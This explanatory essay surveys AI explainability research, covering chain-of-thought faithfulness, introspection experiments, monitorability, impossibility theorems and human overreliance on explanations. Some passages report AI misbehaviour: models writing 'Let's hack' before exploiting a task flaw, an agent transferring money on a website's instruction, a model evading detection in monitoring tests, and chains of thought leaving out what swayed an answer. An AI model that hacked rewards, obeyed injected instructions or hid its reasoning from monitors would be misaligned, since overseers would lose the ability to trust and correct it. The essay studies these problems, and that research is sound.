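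Many researchers nevertheless treat the chain of thought as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable. Among the medical papers, the figure was 16 of 42. A doctor can check whether the argument in a chain of thought is sound, but she can't learn from it what else affected the diagnosis.

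### Reporting on internal states

The hint tests show what models write, but not whether a model has any access to its own workings that an outside observer lacks. The evidence on this is mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it predicted that behaviour better than a second model with the same information did. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

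Plunkett and colleagues came closest to testing an explanation of a decision. They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for several factors, then asked how much each factor counted. The models reported the weights accurately, and they could not have guessed them from common sense because the weights were random. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) notes that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing the calculation as it happened. A lending model with such knowledge could correctly report that it usually gives income twice the weight of address and still be wrong about why it refused a particular applicant.

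*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can observe their current internal states. Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control text. He then added the difference, a known pattern, to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought straight away and connected it with loudness or shouting. The pattern had not yet affected anything the model had written, so the model could not have worked this out by reading its own words.

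Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested, detected and named the injected concept only about 20% of the time, even when it was injected at the most suitable layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that a correct report may include invented details. When Opus 4.1 called the pattern "overly intense", for example, he could not check whether this described anything inside the model.

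In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it did not belong. When he asked about it, the model replied that the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, it replied that the word was intentional. The model's answer therefore depended on its internal state, as a genuine self-report should, but the second answer was wrong because Lindsey had inserted the word.

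Singh and colleagues doubt that such experiments show models observing themselves. A model might detect only that something is unusual and call it an injected thought because the question suggests one. They added trials that used the prompt alone to push the model towards a concept, without changing its activations. Four models with public weights often reported these as injections, even after the researchers had explained the difference. The researchers did not test the models Lindsey used, which are not available outside Anthropic.

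In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a more specific task. Without changing the text, they injected a pattern into the model's internal processing at one of ten places in the text, then asked the model to name the place or answer "none". Three models with public weights found the right place in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. They were less reliable when no pattern was injected, and the weakest wrongly reported an injection in 37% of those trials. The researchers count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if the model's report depends on the anomaly in the right way.

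They also found small groups of components that influence whether the model reports a change. Resetting these suppressed the report even when other components supplied the location. A model can therefore hold information about its own state and leave it out of its answer. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers injected a pattern associated with pain. The pattern changed the models' behaviour, and models could learn to name it without error. But when the researchers simply asked, the models reported it no more often than in comparable controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

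Most of these experiments test whether a model can detect a strong, artificial disturbance. To explain a refused loan, a model would have to identify which of its many ordinary internal states changed the outcome, and these experiments don't show that it can. A model's explanations are no more accurate just because people also misreport their own reasons.

### Why written reasoning is still useful

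A chain of thought can be useful even if it is incomplete. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, some 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, give two reasons to expect it to contain real information about a model's reasoning. Models have to think out loud on hard tasks, and they tend to do so even when they don't need to.

The usual kind of language model has to write down part of any long calculation. For each piece of text, information passes through the model's layers in one direction, which limits the number of steps it can take in sequence. If an early layer needs a result from a late one, the model has to write something down and process it again as input. This does not guarantee that people can understand what the model writes, although it has learned to write from human language and normally uses words with their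 ordinary meanings.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes a similar case, comparing the chain of thought to a scratchpad. Its experiments suggested that the chain of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. The scratchpad comparison also helps explain the hint results. A model can adopt a professor's answer to a multiple-choice question without a scratchpad, so it can leave the professor out of its chain of thought. But it could hardly finish a month-long software project without writing down its plans. Unfortunately, many decisions about people, including most loan decisions, are more like the multiple-choice question.

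When models write down their reasons, they can be very direct. Korbak and colleagues quote models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. Another model wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An engineer investigating that transfer would within minutes have a likely cause to check, without examining the network's internals.

But Korbak and colleagues consider this source of information fragile, because ordinary development decisions could spoil it. If developers greatly scale up training that rewards only correct answers, nothing in particular keeps the model's reasoning in readable English. If they reward the chain of thought for looking safe or polite, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning that has less to do with its decisions. Rewarding only the final answer for its appearance could have a similar but weaker effect, since the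 same weights produce both the answer and the reasoning. New designs might also let models reason at length in numbers that are never turned into words.

An experiment by Chua and Evans illustrates how ratings can discourage honesty. They had GPT-4o score pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair had followed a cue, such as a professor's opinion, but only one admitted it. GPT-4o scored the other response higher. A rater who sees only one finished response cannot tell that the professor's opinion changed the answer, so the admission may look like confusion. The evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for the private reward programs that companies use.

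This is a problem for anyone who wants to give customers the chain of thought as an explanation. Korbak and colleagues warn that publishing it could pressure developers to train it to look good, which might make it less truthful. Keeping it private avoids some of this pressure but leaves customers with only the final answer, where models in Young's test acknowledged far fewer hints than in the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend either publishing it or keeping it private. They also think that training the reasoning directly might sometimes make a model safer, so preserving the chain of thought in every case could be a mistake.

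### Harder to monitor

In AI safety, monitorability is how well a person or program can detect specific properties of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It is a lower standard for a text than explainability, because a warning can be enough for a monitor, while a rejected applicant needs reasons she can use.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this weakness as reassuring because a model that cannot easily change how it writes its reasoning is less able to hide something there. Six months later, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which has much more control. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to modify its chain of thought in 60.9% of cases on reasoning of a certain length, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

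OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, acknowledges that Astra's monitorability has decreased. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it sometimes succeeded in tests where OpenAI had told it to evade detection. OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. Preserving monitorability remains a "core goal" of the company's research, but it also wants ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

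Astra's design also alarmed several safety experts, according to Fortune (2026). It uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. The experts mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning at all.

OpenAI expects the decline to continue. In November, its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better basic training and some design changes help models reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning (the reward-based training behind reasoning models) and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers measured these abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's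 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) similarly warned, based on the institute's own tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

In one of the institute's simulations, the chain of thought made monitoring worse. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it checked only records of GPT-6 Astra's actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought, as Exame reports. In other researchers' tests, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not. OpenAI has not explained its result or published the number of records. The monitor may have accepted the model's justifications, as human readers may do with a fluent explanation. If so, the monitor should judge the actions before it reads the reasons.

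## Could every AI decision be explained?

For some systems, the answer is already yes. A lender that scores applicants with a points table, or with the list of grounds for refusal that Rudin describes, can give each of them a short and exact reason on the spot. Neural networks are harder, and language models harder still. To explain all of a system's decisions, someone would have to provide explanations that meet five conditions:

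1. Each explanation is faithful, so it reports what actually produced the decision.
2. The person concerned can understand and use it.
3. There is one for every case, including those where the usual method fails.
4. It comes in time to matter, which may mean before an appeal deadline or before a driver has to brake.
5. Outsiders with access to the system can check it, because careful reading does not reveal whether an explanation is faithful.

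Current methods meet only some of these conditions. A language model can generate an explanation for any of its answers within seconds, but the explanation may be false. Attribution graphs are better evidence, but they take a lot of an expert's time and often don't produce a satisfying explanation.

### How much reading there would be

In September 2026, OpenAI said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them received only one answer a week, and someone spent one minute reading each answer's explanation, the reading would take 20 million hours a week. That would require 500,000 people working 40 hours a week.

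Experts could not read attribution graphs for every answer. Even at 300 hours per answer, the reading would take 360 billion hours a week, or 9 billion experts working full time, which is more people than are alive.

But if users read the explanations of their own answers, the 20 million hours come to one minute per user. Most of them will never ask why a chatbot suggested a recipe, so a more realistic goal is an explanation that anyone can get on request, with independent checks on a sample. The harder question is whether good explanations exist and whether machines, which would have to produce them, can find them.

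### Does a short explanation have to be wrong?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) argues that some decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both "100% accurate and comprehensible". His example is a lending program that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists every fact and its weight just copies the model, which helps nobody. One that gives only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. He limits the claim to superintelligent systems that act in new and unrestricted domains, and accepts that people can understand simple programs, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe.

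He supports this with a counting argument. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Since a string can encode any decision together with its model and data, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation that is both complete and shorter than the model.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that any real system's decisions are strings that nobody can shorten. It also matters only if an explanation must preserve everything relevant to the decision. If Miller is right about how people explain things, they rarely want that much, and a statement can be true while leaving out most of a model. For example, the invented lender can write, "We refuse everyone with missed payments, whatever their income." That sentence is much shorter than the program and has no exceptions, because even an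 ordinary income would leave such an applicant below the pass mark.

Rudin's objection to simplified imitations of a whole model does not apply to such claims about one decision. But some models allow no claim that is both simple and exact. Suppose a program approves an application when an odd number of 100 yes-or-no facts are true. Changing any one fact reverses the result, so there is no short reason for any of its decisions. Trained networks probably fall between this program and the invented lender's, and the only way to find out where is to look for short reasons for their decisions.

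### The search for the shortest reason

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard this search is. They call a set of facts a "sufficient reason" if it settles the result whatever the other facts are. In one example, having more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points is a sufficient reason for a journal's program to reject a paper.

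Suppose a form has 50 yes-or-no entries, and an analyst suspects that five of them settle the result. To prove this by trial, she would have to run the program on every combination of the other 45, or about 35 trillion runs. If she doesn't know which five to test, she has more than two million sets to choose from.

Cleverer methods can avoid such trials for some kinds of model. The table shows how hard it is to answer three questions about a single decision, where k is any number the analyst chooses.

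| Question | Decision tree | One weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing k facts or fewer reverse the result? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts settle the result? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Do any k facts or fewer settle the result? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Easy" means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, the time needed by every known method grows much faster than that in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no method can avoid this. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. They would stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP-complete problem in one step.

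The entry for decision trees shows that a "hard" problem can matter little in practice. Anyone can explain a tree's decision by reading out the tests on the branch that led to it, and those tests are an exact and sufficient reason. The hard part is proving that no shorter reason exists, but an applicant who gets a reason with six parts will seldom care whether one with five was possible.

These results also describe the worst case. Finding the smallest change that reverses a network's decision is NP-complete, but a bank that changes at most three of 50 yes-or-no entries needs only 20,875 runs, a small job for a computer. Sufficient reasons have no such shortcut, but the analyst could try a few thousand random combinations of the other entries. If the result never changed, she could say that the five facts nearly always determine it. This is weaker than a proof but good enough for many letters.

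Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only yes-or-no inputs and single decisions, and they do not claim that computing time is the right measure of interpretability. When a language model reads a whole loan file, the analyst has a more basic problem, because she must first decide what counts as a fact she can change.

### What attributions cannot tell

Exact reasons can take a lot of computation to find, so engineers often settle for feature attributions such as Shapley values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that common attribution methods can be no better than guessing at questions people often use them to answer, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score or whether a program that reads X-rays reacts to a watermark on the image.

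The proof makes assumptions about the method, the model and the data:

- The method is complete, so the amounts add up to the difference between this case's score and the average score over a baseline set of cases. It is also linear, which means that if a model merely adds up a separate curve for each fact, the amount for a fact depends only on its own curve. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method.
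- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any specified way near the case and in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are.
- The facts vary continuously, and the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns.

Suppose someone then uses only the attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the case. Her test always satisfies

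specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is her chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is her chance of reporting that it is absent when it is. Each is calculated for the model on which the test does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

A hypothetical program that scores applicants only on income shows why. The average applicant scores 60 and a woman who earns $30,000 scores 50, so SHAP must assign −10 to her income. One version of the program might increase the score steadily as income rises. Another might lower the score as income rises from $25,000 to $35,000, then increase it steeply after that. Both versions can give her a 50 and have the same average score, so SHAP would assign the same −10. But a $2,000 raise would increase her score under the first version and lower it under the second.

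Attribution might be more reliable on real programs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also showed that, across a family of very simple curves, the attribution has the wrong sign in at least a quarter of cases. They then trained neural networks on eight real datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on both questions. LIME and two gradient methods could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

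The theorem does not apply if the model is known to be linear, and it covers only conclusions that rest on the attribution alone. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. The woman's lender, for example, can enter an income of $32,000, run the program again and tell her the result. The proof is a good reason to distrust one kind of summary, but it does not apply to counterfactual explanations like this one.

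Other impossibility results are similarly narrow. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that crediting each input separately can fail even on very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, but that crediting whole groups of inputs can work. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when several models are equally good. In *Signal or noise?*, researchers trained networks to read heart traces, using the same data but different random starting values. The networks performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52.

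This is a problem for a scientist who hopes to learn about hearts from such a map. It matters less to a patient whose hospital uses one fixed network, since she wants to know what that network did. Similarly, *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that popular methods give weight to inputs with no statistical link to the outcome. A network can use such an input to cancel noise in another, so the attribution may describe the network correctly and still mislead a reader about the disease.

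### More than one correct circuit

Researchers who look inside a network also face hard searches. They often want to find a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that reproduces some behaviour while the other parts stay fixed. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved that a version of this task stays computationally hard even when they assume away many practical obstacles, and that accepting an approximate answer doesn't help.

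An easier target is a circuit with at least one part it cannot do without, which *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) calls quasi-minimal. In a network with a million parts, a computer can find such a circuit with roughly 20 checks, while making sure that no single part can be removed can take up to about a trillion. A quasi-minimal circuit may not be much use to a reader, though, because it can still contain nearly the whole network.

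*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that has two inputs and six parts. Each part outputs 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of parts output 1. Part 1 copies the second input, parts 2 and 3 copy the first, parts 4 and 5 indicate whether the inputs differ, and part 6 always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel out, so the network outputs its second input. Parts 1 to 5 form a quasi-minimal circuit, which leaves out only part 6.

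Part 1 alone also reproduces the network exactly, and so do parts 2 and 4 together. A researcher who found part 1 would say that the network copies its second input, while one who found parts 2 and 4 would say that it compares the inputs and then corrects for the first. Both accounts predict every output, so more than one explanation can be faithful in this sense. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that different analyses of a language model can likewise produce different circuits for the same behaviour.

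In practice, researchers look for a good circuit without guaranteeing that it is the smallest. The method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) requires computation that grows with roughly the square of the number of places it examines in the network, which is heavy but manageable.

A stronger claim is that there are questions about a network that no general method can answer, however long a computer runs. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proves this for the question of whether a given part ever becomes active. But the proof assumes each part can store any of infinitely many values. Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the proof does not apply to them.

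### Can people learn what a superhuman system knows?

Yampolskiy also argues that a perfectly accurate explanation could be too difficult for any human to understand. He treats the ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was right, such as a chess program's demonstration that its queen sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Such proofs can be arbitrarily long. Engineers could in principle turn any neural network into a huge tree of "if" statements, but people could read it without understanding it. He also expects people to be unable to understand ideas that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high.

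The chess example only partly supports Yampolskiy. The program has to answer every possible defence, and if the opponent had just three legal replies each time, there would be 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play, more than anyone would read. But a good player can often follow the main lines of a combination that she could never have found herself. The argument from IQ is weaker, because the scores rank people against one another and do not measure how difficult an idea is. A far more intelligent system could plausibly make some decisions that no human could understand, but Yampolskiy does not show this for any particular system or estimate how common such decisions would be.

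Chess also offers some direct evidence. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network nevertheless contains many concepts that human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network that people did not yet have and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

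They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. For each concept, they looked for a pattern v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺ stands for the network's activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. The pattern is thus at least as strong in the line AlphaZero chose. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Then they removed another 27.1% of the rest because the patterns were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates were left.

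Four of the world's best players took part. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then tried new ones on the same concepts. The table shows how many times they chose AlphaZero's move.

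| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put the bishop on a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to that square, because the moved pawn made a queen sacrifice possible later. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the idea clever and could explain why it worked.

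Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had four participants and no comparison group, and the players may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. They learned from examples and never received a description of any concept. The study therefore shows that people can pick up some superhuman knowledge, but it doesn't show that anyone can put that knowledge into words. Because the researchers had selected concepts that they could teach to another program, the study also provides little evidence about the concepts they discarded.

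Even so, the result suggests that people can understand some of what a superhuman system discovers. The audience's limited understanding is a greater obstacle to explaining every decision. These players rank in the top 0.004% worldwide and still missed more than half of the puzzles after studying, and a patient who wants to understand a diagnosis has no comparable training.

### Letting AI explain AI

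AI systems could remove the shortage of readers, since they already write many of the labels for the features that sparse autoencoders find. Orgad and colleagues want automated methods to also translate findings into concepts used by the people who need them. A radiologist, for example, wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which she can't tell from a list of pixels. Producing 1.2 billion explanations a week would then depend on computing power.

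Someone would have to check the explainer, however. If the checker is another AI system, it needs checking too, and both systems may miss the same errors. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could tell people highly believable lies tailored to their weaknesses.

An explanation can be tested even if nobody trusts its source. Suppose a language model refuses a loan, and the explanation is that it would have approved the application without the branch manager's note. An ordinary program can delete the note, run the model several times and compare the results. Regulators or independent auditors with access to the model are the obvious people to run such tests. They should choose the cases themselves, because a company could pick the ones in which its explanations pass the test.

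Mathematical proof can provide a stricter test. Hadad and colleagues used software to prove that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the full network for every input in a range. Circuits that researchers had checked only on sample inputs could fail when those inputs changed slightly. The experiments used standard image networks, and each proof can take a lot of computation, so the method is still far from ready for language models.

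People could then check only a sample. If an auditor tests 3,000 randomly chosen explanations and finds no false ones, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 are false. With 1.2 billion answers a week, there could still be up to 1.2 million false explanations a week, and the sample would not show which ones they were. Deleting the manager's note also cannot rule out other causes, such as the applicant's district. To rely on her explanation, an applicant would still need someone to examine her own case.

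## Do explanations make people trust AI when they should?

Many people want AI systems to explain their decisions because they expect explanations to create trust. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual reasoning. Explanations help people understand and predict one another, which is part of how trust develops. If they work the same way with machines, people will trust only the machines they can understand. In one experiment the paper cites, people who saw a joke-recommending program as opaque avoided relying on it, even though they knew it was more accurate than humans.

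Trusting a system is only useful if the system is right, so stated trust has to be separated from reliance. Stated trust is how much confidence people report in a system, and reliance is how often they follow its advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call reliance appropriate if people accept advice that is right and fix advice that is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice.

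Suppose a lending program makes the right recommendation on 80 of 100 applications, and two loan officers each follow it 80 times. The first overrules exactly the 20 wrong recommendations, so all her decisions are right. The second picks 20 recommendations to overrule at random. On average, 16 of those were right, so he makes only 68 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 he would have made by always following the program. Both officers follow the program equally often, and both might say they trust it. An explanation is useful here if it helps the second officer overrule more of the wrong recommendations and fewer of the right ones.

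### Seeing the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone who had a model saw the same predictions. Some learned that the model used two of the facts, and others that it used all eight. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw a black box.

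People who could see the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. They also reported more confidence in it than people with the eight-fact black box had in theirs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions, although following the model exactly would have made them more accurate. The difference in confidence was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

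The last apartment tested whether people could catch a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In both experiments, people who could see the model's weights, including the one that caused the error, corrected the price less than people with a black box did.

The researchers suspected that the weights had given people too much to take in. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. In the third, 1,000 people had written down their own estimates before they saw any model. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice:

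|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The clear two-fact model and the eight-fact black box shifted people's guesses by about the same amount. However, people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than those in the first two experiments did, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd apartments.

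These results don't undermine the case for interpretable models in general. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma rule by studying a model before anyone used it on patients, when they had time to ask whether each part made medical sense. The apartment experiments concern a different task, spotting an error in one case while using the model.

### Convincing even when the program is wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the programs were much more accurate than the people in earlier experiments that had reported benefits from explanations. In one, people working alone identified fake reviews correctly 51.1% of the time, the program 87.0%, and people with the program's help 74.6%. Anything that made these people agree with the program more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood the explanations.

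Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the program were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online either to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Some participants saw only the program's recommendation and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was usually a set of words that LIME had highlighted.

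On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the program alone 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw only the program's confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. That difference was not significant, and explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the program was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

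No automatic method produced reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. People found these arguments convincing, even though they could not reflect how the program reached its answers. The book reviews were a partial exception. When the program misjudged a review, people who saw highlighted words did 5% better than people who saw only the program's confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to be careful.

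Experts can be misled too. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that an ordinary model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4% over the baseline. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

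Those explanations did reveal the fault. They highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician could use this only if she noticed the highlighted area, realised it was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and worked out the right answer herself.

Other medical studies have similar results or leave the main question open. In an experiment covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a saliency map raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but it tested only cases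 in which the advice was correct. Such a study can show that explanations reduce underreliance, but it cannot detect overreliance.

### Hundreds of experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) draws on 420 papers and covers only generative AI. Both express results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.5 means that one group did better by half a standard deviation.

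| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of explanations | Not significant | Larger gains over people alone |

A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people did better with AI than alone, but people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. In one set of experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

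Bansal and colleagues' objection also applies to the 2026 result, which appears to favor explanations. The AI in these experiments usually made better decisions than the people, so explanations could have improved results simply by making people agree with it more. Vaccaro and colleagues also stress that the comparison is exploratory. Experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers.

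### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer an account that would explain most of these results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough.

A simplified version of the argument needs only a little algebra. Suppose a right answer is worth V to the person deciding, she believes that the program is right with probability p, and checking costs her c but always reveals a mistake. Following the program without checking is worth pV on average, and checking is worth V − c. Checking therefore pays only if

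c < (1 − p) × V

Suppose a program is right 80% of the time and a right answer is worth $10 to the person using it. She should check its answer if checking takes less than $2 worth of her time and effort. Without an explanation, she can only check by doing the whole task herself. If that takes less than $2 worth of effort, she will do it anyway, and an explanation adds little. If doing the task and checking the explanation would both take more than that, she will follow the program either way. The explanation makes a difference only when doing the task takes more than $2 worth of effort and checking the explanation takes less.

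Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suit this test because following a marked path is much easier than finding one. In easy mazes, people overrelied on the AI just as much with explanations as without them. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, more so when they were easier to understand. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers, which corresponds to a higher V.

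In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. Someone judging an argument for an answer to a logic question more or less has to solve the question, and someone pricing an apartment with a model whose eight weights are visible has to do a lot of arithmetic before the weights are useful.

Explanations sometimes make overreliance worse, which the cost of checking alone does not explain. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) offer a likely reason in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people seldom examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. This raises p in the formula. If an explanation makes the program look 90% reliable instead of 80%, the most that checking is worth falls from $2 to $1, so a person who would have spent $1.50 on checking now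 accepts the answer. An explanation can therefore make people less willing to check even while it makes checking easier.

This combined account fits the evidence well, but partly after the fact, since only the maze studies set out to vary the effort of checking. Those studies also used an artificial task and a simulated AI. In real work, V may be higher than in an experiment, because clinicians reading written cases have no real patient at risk, but they may have much less time to check.

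Designers can make it harder for people to skip the effort of checking an AI's suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Together, these three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing everything at once, though people still made some mistakes by following the AI that they would have avoided on their own. The success of making people choose first fits the third apartment experiment, because someone who already has her own answer can compare it with the program's with little extra effort.

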